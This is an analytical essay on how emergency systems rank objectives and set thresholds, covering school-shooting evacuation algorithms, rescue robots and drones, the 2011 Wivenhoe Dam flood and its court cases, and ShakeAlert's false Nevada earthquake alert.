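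Lavalle-Rivera and colleagues tried values of R from 6 to 14 in simulations. At low values, the program kept people in place even when they could probably have left safely, and at high values it sent them out too soon. The researchers chose 10, which gave the fewest casualties in three of the four combinations of building and starting positions, while 8 was best in the fourth. Although the program did not put casualties first when choosing a route, the researchers did when choosing the weight R.

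C-CASTERS also plans for crowding. A single door lets about two people through per second, so the program reserves space along each route and tells everyone else to wait a few seconds or go another way. The researchers compared it with Naive ASTERS, their earlier algorithm, which plans the same way but ignores crowding, and with Natural Response, which follows simple rules drawn from expert advice and the American "Run, Hide, Fight" guidance. Natural Response sends people to an exit if the shooter is at least seven path lengths away and otherwise tells them to hide in the nearest room.

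The researchers simulated two schools. The Cyclic School has 70 locations, including two exits, and linked corridors that let people and the shooter move in loops. It held 156 people when everyone started in a room and 272 when some started in the corridors. The Acyclic School has 55 locations, no loops, and 330 or 510 people. They ran 20 simulations of up to five minutes for each combination of settings.

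| Algorithm | Average casualties, Cyclic School | Average casualties, Acyclic School |
|---|---|---|
| C-CASTERS | 24.01 | 24.20 |
| Naive ASTERS | 35.52 | 43.49 |
| Natural Response | 37.36 | 75.40 |

C-CASTERS had about a third fewer casualties than either alternative in the Cyclic School, but Naive ASTERS did slightly better in the Acyclic School when everyone started in a room.

In the Cyclic School, counting escapes reverses the ranking. The next table shows the results when everyone, including the shooter, started in a room. The last column is the remainder.

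| Algorithm | Casualties | Escaped | Still inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CASTERS | 10.5% | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Naive ASTERS | 14.6% | 76.0% | 9.4% |
| Natural Response | 17.0% | 80.4% | 2.6% |

C-CASTERS had both the fewest casualties and the fewest escapes in every setting the researchers tried in this school. A school district that chose its software by the share of pupils who escaped would therefore have rejected the algorithm with the fewest casualties.

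The casualty count is also flawed because it treats everyone still inside after five minutes as unharmed. Lavalle-Rivera and colleagues chose that cut-off because most shootings in a database they consulted had ended by then, but some last longer. Suppose the same share of the people still inside later became casualties under each algorithm. Using the figures in the table above, Naive ASTERS would have fewer total casualties than C-CASTERS if that share exceeded about 16%, and Natural Response would have fewer than C-CASTERS if it exceeded about 20%. The less aggressive of the two hypothetical plans remains better unless more than half of the people still inside are harmed. A better measure would be expected casualties by the end of the emergency, which requires an estimate of how long the danger will last.

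The simulation can't show how many lives the algorithm would save in a real school. Its evacuees follow instructions immediately, while frightened children may freeze, follow their friends or never receive the message. The simulated shooter picks rooms at random and doesn't respond to where people go. Anyone in his line of sight and within three path lengths counts as a casualty, a rule the researchers call unrealistic but useful for consistent comparison. They also chose R using the same two schools in which they measured the results, so the algorithm may do worse in a building it hasn't been tuned for. The comparison between algorithms is more informative than the casualty figures, but it could also change if people obeyed some instructions more readily than others, since "wait three seconds, then leave" is harder to follow than "hide".

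### When people may not comply

*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) plans for people who may not cooperate. In its main example, a rescue robot finds someone who has fallen and can't get up. The robot can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a first responder, such as a firefighter. The survivor may refuse, but first responders are scarce. The system uses research on social identity to estimate how likely the survivor is to feel part of the same group as the victim and therefore help.

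The robot chooses its action by solving a problem of this form:

minimise the expected cost, subject to P(safety goal reached within limit B) ≥ p

Lestingi and colleagues model the choices, the possible human responses and the delays in a rescue. A program called UPPAAL Stratego then searches for a strategy that meets a safety requirement while minimizing either the expected duration of the rescue or the expected use of first responders. The requirement might be a 95% probability that the victim receives help within five minutes.

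The robot treats safety as a constraint. Suppose that asking the survivor gives a 96% chance of help within five minutes, while calling a first responder gives 99.5% but takes a firefighter away from other work. Both options meet the 95% requirement, so the robot asks the survivor. A robot following a strict priority order would call the firefighter. In a thousand such decisions, asking the survivor would leave an average of 40 people without help in time, compared with 5 if the robot called the firefighter. Asking the survivor may still be right if the firefighters save more people elsewhere, but the robot's calculation can show this only if it includes those people.

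The researchers tested the strategies in 4,000 runs of a separate evacuation simulator. In the scenario with 800 evacuees and nine first responders, people evacuated faster with these strategies than with no robot, a robot that always asked survivors, or an earlier system called IDEA. Evacuation took about as long as with a robot that always called first responders, but required fewer calls. In a broader mix of scenarios, most of the differences were negligible. Fallen people in this simulator eventually resume evacuating by themselves, and the main comparisons are of evacuation time and number of calls, so the results provide little evidence about deaths from delayed help.

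A second experiment shows that the wording of the safety goal affects who is rescued. One survivor can help only one of two victims, one of whom is a child. When the goal was to complete a rescue, saving either victim met it, and the strategy shortened the rescue but did not consistently improve the child's chances compared with choosing at random. When the researchers wrote priority for the child into the goal, the chance of rescuing the child within the requirements rose substantially and the rescue took slightly longer.

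Lestingi and colleagues describe their strategies as safe by construction, but that safety depends on the model's assumptions. If the system overestimates how willing survivors are to help, the true chance of timely help may be well below the required level. When the model predicted that help would arrive within the stricter of two time limits, it was wrong in up to about 7% of cases in the independent simulator. That is fairly accurate for a simulation, but the researchers trained the system's estimate of cooperation on data from the same simulator. They acknowledge that people in real emergencies may behave differently.

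### Drones that earn points for reaching someone

*Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (Mendoza, Kalanther et al., 2025) simulates a person trying to reach a safe zone while fire spreads through a city. One drone flies high and searches a wide area. Another flies low, looks for the person in places hidden from above, and leads them to safety.

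Panic makes the person harder to find and slower to escape. At each step, the simulation updates a panic level between 0 and 1, based on factors such as nearby fire and the distance to safety. At a level of 0.6, the person's movement is 40% towards the safe zone and 60% towards an imagined crowd.

The drones learn from a shared reward. They earn 10 points when the low drone reaches the person. Until then, they earn smaller amounts for keeping the person in view and getting closer, adjusted for elapsed time. The reward doesn't depend on whether the person goes near the fire or reaches the safe zone, so the drones would earn the same 10 points for reaching someone beside the flames.

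The reward is therefore a weighted sum of several terms, none of which measures safety. Reaching the person is a sensible stand-in for safety only if the drone can then lead them out, and Mendoza and colleagues assume it can. In their simulation, once the drone arrives, the person stops panicking and follows it along an efficient path.

Under that assumption, the drones recovered much of the time lost to panic. Constant panic nearly doubled the time it took to reach safety. In the main tests, the drones reached the person in 61% to 71% of runs. When the researchers let the person start and finish almost anywhere on the map, the rate fell to just over 40%. When the drones reached the person in this wider test, they eliminated more than 70% of the delay caused by panic. If they made no difference in the other runs, the average reduction across the wider test would be only about 30%.

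Leaving safety terms out of the reward might do little harm with one evacuee, because the drones have nobody else to choose. Mendoza and colleagues hope to extend the system to several people. Under the same reward, drones would earn as many points for reaching someone standing safely in a park as for reaching someone trapped near the fire, so the reward would favor going to whoever was closer. The simulation already tracks the fire and the safe zone, so the designers could base the reward on how much people are exposed to the fire and whether they reach the safe zone.

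## Wivenhoe Dam, 2011: a ranked list of objectives in a real flood

In January 2011 four engineers had to apply a ranked list of objectives while a flood filled Wivenhoe Dam, the large reservoir above Brisbane in Queensland, Australia. The engineers, rather than software, chose the releases. They used computer models to predict how high the lake would rise, picked a strategy from a written manual and told staff at the dam how far to open the gates. The *Wivenhoe and Somerset Dams Optimisation Study* (2014) later simulated many possible floods under a revised version of the rules. An inquiry, a misconduct investigation and a class action all examined the engineers' decisions. Almost everyone involved accepted the ranking, but they disagreed about what it required on a given day.

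### Five objectives and four strategies

The dam stores drinking water, which is a reason to keep it full, and holds back floods, which is a reason to keep it empty. The operators divide the space at a fixed height called the full supply level, 67 m above the national height datum. They keep the water below that level for drinking and use the space above it to hold floodwater for a few days, releasing it more slowly than it arrived.

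Only about half of the Brisbane River's catchment lies above the dam. Below it, Lockyer Creek joins the river at Lowood, and the Bremer River joins it just above Moggill, the last gauge before the city. The engineers could not hold back this water, so they had to fit their releases around it.

Seqwater's *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2009) was in force during the flood. Seqwater is the state-owned company that runs Wivenhoe and the smaller Somerset Dam upstream. Its manual lists five objectives in descending order of importance:

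1. Ensure the structural safety of the dams.
2. Give urban areas the best possible protection from flooding.
3. Minimise disruption to rural life in the river valleys.
4. Finish the flood with the lake at full supply level.
5. Minimise harm to plants and animals along the river while the lake drains.

Four strategies turn the list into instructions for the gates at Wivenhoe.

| Strategy | Predicted peak of the lake | Main concern | Limit on releases |
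|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Rural life, chiefly keeping low bridges open | 1,900 m³/s |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Changing from rural life to urban areas | 3,500 m³/s |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Urban areas | 4,000 m³/s |
| W4 | Above 74 m | The dam's structure | None |

The limits correspond to effects downstream. At about 1,900 m³/s, the river covers Mt Crosby Weir Bridge. The upper limits for non-damaging floods are 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 m³/s at Moggill. W1 also has five finer steps, in which the engineers stop protecting one river crossing after another as the lake rises in 25 cm increments.

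The strategies therefore apply the top three objectives in reverse, starting with the third. It limits releases while the lake is low, and the two above it take over as the predicted level rises. This is consistent with a strict order as long as every release that W1 permits leaves the dam and the city equally safe. The bridges are then only a tie-breaker, as gate wear is in Barcelona's sewers.

But the tie depends on the prediction. Water that the engineers hold back to keep a bridge open takes up space that the city may need two days later. At 68.5 m the lake contains 171,000 megalitres (ML, 1,000 cubic metres each) of floodwater, according to figures the New South Wales Court of Appeal gave in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). At 75.5 m, just below the level at which an emergency spillway starts to open, it contains 1,160,000 ML. Under W1,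 the engineers can therefore use up to about 15% of the usable flood storage to keep bridges open. This margin works as a tolerance, although the manual doesn't use that term.

The space above 68.5 m can fill quickly. The court considered a storm that brings in 8,000 m³/s while the engineers release 3,000 m³/s to spare the city. The lake gains 18,000 ML an hour and rises from 68.5 m to 74 m in about 41 hours. After that, W4 allows the engineers to release as much as the dam's safety requires, even if this floods the city.

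The emergency spillway has three sections, each blocked by an embankment called a fuse plug, designed to wash away if the lake gets too high. The first washes away at a lake level of about 75.7 m. Nobody can control the flow once a plug has washed away, and the dam has no flood storage until workers rebuild the plug. If the first two plugs washed away, the emergency spillway alone would send more than 5,400 m³/s down the river, enough to flood parts of Ipswich and Brisbane.

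The manual also addresses the problem seen in the invented Barcelona storms, where water stored during one storm left no room for the next. Engineers must normally empty the flood storage within seven days of the peak, even if this floods some bridges.

### The flood of January 2011

Queensland had just had its wettest December on record, and the ground was saturated. On 2 January the engineers ended an earlier flood operation with the lake at 67.1 m. They closed the gates so that volunteers could try to return fish to the lake. The forecasts at the time did not predict significant rain.

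*Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a peer-reviewed case study, summarises what happened next, based on Seqwater's own March 2011 report. At 8 am on 8 January, when it became clear that the lake would pass 68.5 m, the engineers moved from W1 straight to W3. In this account, they skipped W2 because its instructions would have made them close the gates further.

The manual contradicts itself on this point. Under its flowchart, engineers use W2 if they expect the lake to peak between 68.5 m and 74 m and the river to stay below 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 m³/s at Moggill. That morning's figures led to W2. But the description of W2, four pages later, also requires the flow at each gauge to stay below its natural peak, the highest flow the river would reach there without water from the dam. Those peaks were 530 m³/s at Lowood and 770 m³/s at Moggill, and the dam was already releasing 940 m³/s.

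The natural-peak rule makes sense in a small flood, since it stops the operators from making the river higher than it would have been without a dam. But on 8 January the tributaries were carrying little water, so moving from W1 to W2 would have lowered the permitted flow at Lowood from as much as 1,900 m³/s to 530 m³/s, just as the city was gaining priority over the bridges. The lake would have risen faster, leaving less room to protect the city later. The ranking was the same in the flowchart and the text, so the error was in the instructions for carrying it out.

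The heaviest rain was still to come. Inflow to the lake exceeded 10,000 m³/s on two separate days and stayed above 5,000 m³/s for 13 hours. Specialists later estimated that rain as intense as the heaviest of it would be expected less than once in 2,000 years. At 8 am on 11 January, with the lake on course to pass 74 m, the engineers switched to W4. They increased releases to protect the dam, accepting that the water would combine with high flows from tributaries and flood urban areas. The lake peaked at 74.97 m, 0.73 m below the first fuse plug, and had fallen to 66.89 m by 19 January.

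### A breach of the manual and a near-optimal result

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry, which the state government set up that month, rejected Seqwater's account of 8 January. From gate records, situation reports and emails, it concluded that the engineers had not considered leaving W1 until the afternoon of 9 January. They raised the releases at 7 pm that day but recorded no change of strategy. In the commission's view, the March report was a reconstruction of what the engineers should have done, and they had operated the dam in breach of the manual on 8 and 9 January. Claims Journal (2012) reported the commission's finding that Seqwater had used the wrong release strategy in the lead-up to the Brisbane flooding.

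The releases alone could not settle the question, because for most of those two days the dam let out about 1,300 m³/s, which is below the limits of both W1 and W3. An engineer protecting the bridges and one protecting the city could have left the gates in the same position. A strict order is easy to audit when the inspector knows which rule was in force and what the decision-maker predicted, but here those facts were in dispute.

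The commission's engineering consultant, WMAwater, found that the dam had reduced the flood nearly as much as possible, but noted that no single strategy is best for every flood. Another engineering firm estimated that the two dams had lowered the water in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 m. The floods that summer killed 33 people and left three missing, but the case study attributes none of the deaths to the operation of the dams.

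These findings can all be true, because the breach concerns which rule the engineers were following, whereas the consultant looked at what happened to the water. But the engineer McMahon (2018), in *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe dam*, points out that the commission never ran the obvious test, which was to model the flood again with the releases the manual required, based on the best available rainfall forecast.

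The commission did say, with hindsight, that higher releases might have been justified on the afternoon of 9 January and that the engineers could have stopped protecting the bridges by then. It added that this would have meant relying on very uncertain forecasts.

Releasing 3,000 m³/s instead of 1,300 m³/s frees about 6,100 ML of storage an hour. Near the top of the lake, 250,000 ML corresponds to a depth of 1.5 m, so five hours of higher releases on the afternoon of 9 January would have lowered the peak by less than 20 cm. The same increase from 8 am on 8 January, 35 hours before the engineers raised the releases, would have freed about 214,000 ML, or well over a metre of depth. This rough arithmetic leaves out the tributaries and any later change in the releases, so it doesn't show how much of Brisbane would have stayed dry. It does suggest that the day on which protecting the city took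 priority mattered more than the last few hours spent protecting the bridges.

The inquiry asked Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission (CMC) to investigate whether the engineers' documents and testimony pointed to a crime or misconduct. The CMC hired John Jerrard, a retired judge, to examine the material, and cleared the engineers in August 2012. According to the CMC's *CMC finalises examination of Wivenhoe Dam engineers' conduct*, Jerrard noted that the inquiry had not criticised the switch to W4, although the switch inevitably flooded parts of Brisbane. The dispute was over earlier decisions about the bridges and the city.

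### What counts as a predicted level

The owner of a flooded sporting goods store in Brisbane led a class action in the neighbouring state of New South Wales on behalf of about 6,500 people and businesses. The plaintiff argued mainly that the engineers had based their releases on rain that had already fallen, had put protecting bridges ahead of protecting the city, and had planned releases over many days as though little rain would fall downstream. The trial judge found for the plaintiff, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' summary of *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). He assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater, another state water company, and 20% to the State of Queensland. SunWater and the state later agreed to pay A$440m, while Seqwater appealed.

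Much of the appeal depended on how the engineers should have predicted the lake's level. Suppose the flood storage holds 50,000 ML. Rain that has already fallen will add 100,000 ML, forecast rain would add another 140,000 ML, and the engineers plan to release 120,000 ML over the same period. These four volumes are invented, but the levels come from the dam's storage table.

| What the engineers count | Water above 67 m (ML) | Lake level | Strategy |
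|---|---|---|---|
| Water already in the lake | 50,000 | Below 68.5 m | W1 |
| The same, plus rain that has fallen | 150,000 | Below 68.5 m | W1 |
| The same, plus forecast rain | 290,000 | 69.5 m | W2 or W3 |
| The same, minus planned releases | 170,000 | Just below 68.5 m | W1 |

Every row has the same lake, weather and ranking, but the third calculation puts the city first and the others put the bridges first.

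The trial judge had read the manual as requiring the third calculation, in which engineers use forecasts up to four days ahead and assume that no water leaves the dam in the meantime. The appeal judges agreed with him about the forecasts. They thought it reasonably clear that the manual's instruction to use "the best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available at the time" covered rain still to come.

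They disagreed with him about the releases. They held that an engineer could start from inflows alone, but that nothing in the manual required anyone to keep ignoring water leaving the lake. At 1,300 m³/s the dam releases about 112,000 ML a day, which is almost a metre of lake level when the lake is at 68.5 m. Over a four-day forecast, an engineer who ignored the releases would count at least four times that volume as still in the lake.

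Engineers can count releases when predicting the lake level by starting with W1 and checking whether releases within its limits would keep the lake below 68.5 m. If not, they move up to the next strategy. Without this procedure, counting releases seems circular, which is an argument for ignoring them. The strategy limits the releases, the releases affect the predicted level, and the predicted level determines the strategy. Checking the strategies in order still depends on the forecast, but it doesn't count water that will have been released before the peak.

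The manual also mixes predicted and actual levels. W4 applies when engineers predict that the lake will exceed 74 m, but under a later paragraph it normally starts when the lake reaches 74 m. The W1 instructions end by requiring a change of strategy if the lake actually reaches 68.5 m. With inflows of thousands of cubic metres a second, an engineer who waits for the actual level may change strategy a day or more after one who acts on a forecast.

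The Court of Appeal accepted the ranking itself. It summarised the basic considerations as preventing structural failure "above all else" and, so long as the dam is safe, preventing urban flooding. The engineers use the predicted water level to decide which of these to concentrate on. The judges added that under W4 the engineers can end up causing hundreds of millions of dollars of damage in Ipswich and Brisbane to reduce the risk of a collapse that would cause more.

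The court did not expect the engineers to apply the manual's numbers with great precision. The manual changes strategies at round figures such as 68.5 m and 74 m, and nothing in it depends on a difference smaller than 25 cm. Staff also read the level from a gauge that wind and waves can affect. The court therefore accepted that 67.1 m was for practical purposes the full supply level, so ending the earlier flood operation on 2 January was not negligent.

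The judges described the manual as partly prescriptive and partly a guide to professional judgement. It also formally allows the senior engineer to depart from its rules after trying to consult Seqwater's chairperson and the head of the state department responsible. Nobody took those steps in January 2011, although the engineers considered doing so at one point.

Seqwater won partly because the judges rejected the no-release assumption, on which the trial judge had based his findings about 6 to 9 January, and partly because they applied a more lenient legal test. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The court held that departing from the manual would not by itself meet that test. Nor was it enough for the plaintiff's expert to produce simulations in which better-timed releases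 reduced the flood. The plaintiff had to show that no reasonably competent engineer could have done what these engineers did. The decision therefore doesn't establish that their releases were the best available, or that they left W1 at the right time.

The flood victims asked Australia's highest court to hear a further appeal. It refused with costs on 12 April 2022, according to the High Court of Australia's *Results of Applications Listed at Canberra* (2022). Their lawyer told InDaily Queensland, in *Dam devastation* (2022), that they could not appeal any further.

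Anyone turning the 2009 manual into software would have had to decide in advance how to define the predicted level, whether the flowchart or the text prevails for W2, and how much weight to give a doubtful forecast. An engineer who sees that the text of W2 makes no sense while the lake is rising can seek permission to depart from it, but a program that followed the text literally would have reduced the releases.

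### Acting on a forecast that may be wrong

The dispute over forecasts continued in later versions of the manual. Revision 11 (2013) has three strategies for Wivenhoe, which focus on bridges, urban flooding and the dam's safety. McMahon matches them to W1, W3 and W4, so W2 has no counterpart. He thinks the bigger change is that the engineers can now act on predictions only if they are "likely" or "very likely". The engineers judge whether a rainfall forecast is good enough to use, whereas the 2009 manual required them to use the best one available.

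The 2014 optimisation study defended the change by arguing that weather models are least accurate for the intense rain that matters most. They are also unreliable at predicting where in the catchment the rain will fall, and a storm that misses the upper catchment by a few kilometres may fill the tributaries instead of the lake. McMahon answers that ignoring the forecast amounts to predicting that the rain will stop, which is usually a worse guess. He would base releases on the most probable rainfall, make some allowance for the most dangerous, and correct the plan as the rain arrives.

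McMahon concedes that his approach would sometimes release too much water and raise the river for a storm that never comes. But he argues that these mistakes would happen in smaller floods, while the benefits would come in the largest ones. In the optimisation study's modelling, allowing higher flows downstream likewise improved the results in very large floods but risked flooding houses unnecessarily in others. McMahon's paper compares the two manuals without simulating the 2011 flood, so it doesn't show how much his method would have helped Brisbane.

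How much a ranking helps with this choice depends on the size of the early release. If the release would cover some bridges but flood no houses, a strict order gives a clear answer. Protecting the city outranks keeping the bridges open, so the engineers should release the water if that makes urban flooding even slightly less likely. This is the any-chance rule again, and following it would put bridges under water in almost every storm. The 68.5 m threshold prevents this by letting the engineers disregard the danger to the city until the predicted level reaches that height.

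If the early release is large enough to flood houses, the ranking gives no answer, because there are flooded houses on both sides. Suppose it would flood 200 houses if the storm fades and 4,000 if it arrives, while waiting would flood none if the storm fades and 10,000 if it arrives. With a probability p that the storm arrives, the expected numbers are:

Release early: 200 × (1 − p) + 4,000 × p

Wait: 10,000 × p

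Releasing early floods fewer houses on average if p is above about 3.2%. If the storm has a 30% chance, the most probable forecast is that it will fade, and an engineer who planned only for that outcome would wait. The case for releasing early would therefore rest mainly on McMahon's allowance for the most dangerous rainfall. A rule that requires the storm to be "likely" would also make the engineer wait, which would flood 3,000 houses on average, compared with 1,340 for releasing early.

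In these numbers, a house that engineers flood deliberately counts the same as one that the storm floods. Residents may see a difference, especially if the storm then fades. Engineers who expect an inquiry have a reason to wait until the rain has fallen, because a release is easier to defend once the water is already in the lake.

A major rewrite of the manual in November 2014 drew on the optimisation study. The manual had reached Revision 16 by 2021, and Revision 18 is dated November 2024. Seqwater no longer operates the dams under strategies W1 to W4.

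### Why the dam ranks above the people below it

Incident commanders put life first and property last, but at Wivenhoe the first objective is to protect a piece of property. Human life isn't among the five objectives. It appears in the preface, which gives the reason for clear procedures as to "minimise impacts to life and property", and in a requirement that Seqwater make all practical attempts to contact its chairperson and the responsible official if a release is likely to endanger life or property.

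The objective of keeping the dam structurally safe is meant to protect the people downstream. Wivenhoe is built mainly of rock around a central core, and water flowing over the top could wash it away. The manual calls the consequences of a failure catastrophic. The objective also covers Somerset Dam, because its collapse during a major flood could send enough water into Wivenhoe to destroy that dam too. The manual puts the chance of a flood high enough to overtop Wivenhoe at about one in 100,000 in any year.

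This stand-in is better than most. Operators can measure a lake's level at night during a storm, when nobody could reliably estimate deaths. Most of the people whom a large release endangers would also be in the water's path if the dam collapsed. When engineers open the gates, they expose much the same population to a smaller flood, with some warning, to protect it from a far larger one with little warning.

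The stand-in can still fail if the danger to the dam is very small. Suppose a collapse would kill 10,000 people and a release that floods the city would kill five on average. The release saves more lives than it takes only if it reduces the probability of collapse by more than 0.05 percentage points. If it reduces that probability by one in a billion, it prevents 0.00001 expected deaths and causes five. A strict order with the dam's safety at the top would require the release in both cases.

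The manual avoids this mainly through its trigger, since W4 begins only when the predicted level exceeds 74 m. The dam's crest is at 80 m, and the lake peaked about 5 m below it in 2011. The safe margin was smaller, because the fuse plugs start to give way at 75.7 m and the water they release can't be controlled. Large releases before the lake reaches that level therefore protect the city from an uncontrolled flood as well as protecting the dam. W4 also requires the engineers to limit the effects downstream as much as they can, so the lack of a maximum release doesn't oblige them to open every gate fully.

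Goulburn-Murray Water's flood policy also puts the dam first, but it puts human life downstream second. Wivenhoe's second objective is to protect urban areas from flooding, which the engineers judge mainly by whether the flow at Moggill stays below 4,000 m³/s. The two lists would usually lead to the same releases, since most people in danger are in flooded suburbs. They differ on low rural bridges, where a driver can drown and floodwater may block an ambulance. Goulburn-Murray Water's policy ranks that danger second, while Wivenhoe's list ranks it third, under rural disruption.

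## Automatic earthquake alerts: one false, others never sent

An earthquake alert must go out within seconds, whereas the engineers at Wivenhoe had hours to decide whether a rainfall forecast was good enough to act on. The designers of earthquake early-warning systems therefore decide in advance how much evidence an alert needs, and software applies their rule. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs with universities and other partners, serves California, Oregon and Washington. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts operates in nearly 100 countries, often where there is no other warning system. In December 2025 ShakeAlert warned people about an earthquake that did not happen. In February 2023 Google's system sent only 469 of its strongest alerts for a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye.

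### From the first waves to the phone

An earthquake produces two main kinds of seismic wave. P-waves travel through rock at about 6 km a second and rarely cause strong shaking. S-waves do more damage but travel at only about 3.5 km a second. An early-warning system detects the P-waves of an earthquake that has already begun and sends an alert that can overtake the S-waves.

McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, describe how ShakeAlert does this with about 1,400 seismic stations:

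1. A program called EPIC combines P-wave readings from at least four stations to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude.
2. Two other programs revise the magnitude as the fault continues to break. One uses the strength of shaking across the network, and the other uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved.
3. Another program calculates how strongly the ground is likely to shake at each distance and draws contours around the affected areas.
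4. If the magnitude and shaking exceed set thresholds, the system publishes a message. Phone companies, apps and operators of machinery such as trains then act on it automatically.

Where stations are close together, the first message usually comes 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake starts, and many phones receive it 0.5 to 5 seconds later. If the alert reaches phones 8 seconds after the start, the S-waves have already travelled 28 km. Anyone closer than that gets no warning, while someone 100 km away gets about 20 seconds. McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to follow the standard advice to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on.

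A human check would use up that time. USGS staff are on watch around the clock, but they examine the data only after an alert has gone out, a ShakeAlert scientist explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). If they spent 30 seconds checking the data first, the S-waves would travel more than 130 km before the alert arrived. For a magnitude 7 earthquake, ShakeAlert predicts moderate or stronger shaking out to about 120 km, so everyone in that area would get the alert too late.

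### Thresholds for each channel

Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake, while the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale measures its effects at a particular place. MMI 3 is weak shaking, which may feel like a truck passing the house. MMI 4 is light, MMI 5 moderate and MMI 6 strong. ShakeAlert mainly aims to give people usable warning of shaking at MMI 6 or above, but every channel for alerting the public has a lower threshold.

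| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum predicted shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | MMI 4 |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | MMI 3 |
| Android "Be Aware" (silent) | 4.5 | MMI 3 |
| Android "Take Action" (loud) | 4.5 | MMI 5 |

Wireless Emergency Alerts are government messages that reach phones without an app. Machinery can respond at a separate threshold. For example, BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, automatically slows its trains if the estimated intensity is above MMI 4.

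USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* for extending the system to Alaska distinguishes the target threshold, the level of shaking that people need to be warned about, from the lower alert threshold at which messages are sent. One reason the alert threshold is lower is that the contours show median shaking, and some places shake much harder than that. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom compared alert thresholds using records of 143 earthquakes. An alert threshold equal to the target misses some places that need a warning, while a lower one sends more "precautionary" alerts, which go to people who experience shaking below the target level. The best thresholds in their analysis maximised correct alerts and sent most of the precautionary ones to places where people would probably still feel some shaking.

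The other reason is time, because the estimated magnitude of a large earthquake rises over several seconds and the alert area grows with it. McGuire and colleagues found that predicted MMI 5 shaking doesn't extend 100 km from the epicentre until the estimate reaches about magnitude 6.7, typically 5 to 10 seconds after the first alert. In their tests, warning times were much shorter with an MMI 5 threshold than with an MMI 4 one. Android's loud alert may therefore come too late for some of the people in most danger, even though its threshold is below the level at which shaking becomes strong.

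A low threshold also means alerting people who feel nothing. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake caused damage and injuries in Mendocino County in June 2026, ShakeAlert notifications went to well over a million people. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reported that phones sounded in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord, although most people in the region felt no movement. The designers had accepted such distant alerts because, as Robert de Groot of USGS explained, the low threshold gives people near the epicentre more time to react.

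### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

Just after 8 am on 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and California warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Alerts went out as far away as San Francisco (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). ShakeAlert's automatic summary, produced about five minutes later, listed predicted shaking of MMI 5 in Carson City, 4 in Reno and South Lake Tahoe, and 3 in Sacramento (ShakeAlert, 2025). Sacramento therefore met MyShake's alert threshold but not the one for Wireless Emergency Alerts. The same was presumably true of the Bay Area, which is farther away.

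USGS soon cancelled the alert, but some people had already acted on it. At least one television station reported the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. 2 News Nevada (2025) reported that Lyon County, Nevada, had to ask residents not to call 911.

According to USGS's preliminary explanation, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026), the system interpreted data from five seismometers near the state border as an earthquake. Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data centres were malfunctioning. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in an urban area, picked up local noise. The software has safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

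Graff had reported some of the background in December. The director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory said a faulty power system at one Nevada station had played a part. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run ShakeAlert, said this station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

Requiring readings from at least four stations gives strong protection against independent faults. Suppose each station gives a false reading in one minute out of 10,000. The chance that four particular stations do so in the same minute is then one in 10,000 trillion. But if three of them depend on a single communications link that fails equally often, a broken link and one other fault are enough to trigger a false alert, and the chance rises to one in 100 million. In Nevada, three separate faults produced five readings. If the system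 had counted the three linked stations as one, it would have had only three sources of evidence and sent no alert. Counting stations this way would protect against a rare failure, but it would also delay real alerts wherever many stations share a link.

ShakeAlert has another safeguard, the Alert Pause, for first magnitude estimates that are too high. For up to 5 seconds after the first alert, the system sends alerts only to places within 100 km of the estimated epicentre. More data arrive during the pause, and the estimate often falls. When a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in 2023, the first estimate was 6.4, but 5 seconds later it had fallen to 5.5. McGuire and colleagues say the pause kept needless emergency alerts from reaching Sacramento. In December 2025, the estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last, so the pause could only delay the distant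 alerts.

BART's trains should not have slowed that morning, because the predicted intensity was only MMI 3 even in Sacramento, which is closer to the supposed epicentre than BART's network is.

Five members of Congress from California wrote to USGS on 10 December (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) to ask why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards existed, how the agency was working with state and local officials to assess the effects, and what criteria determined whether an alert went out. The January account covers the first question and part of the second. According to that account, USGS is also changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. The agency doesn't appear to have published a fuller report or a reply to the letter since.

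De Groot told KQED that this was the first "through and through" false alert, meaning one sent when there was no earthquake. MyShake had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. It had also woken users at 3:19 am in October 2023, seven hours before a scheduled test, because of a time-zone mix-up.

Missed earthquakes have been more common than false alerts. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes between October 2019 and September 2023. The system mislocated seven of the missed earthquakes and underestimated the magnitude of the other five.

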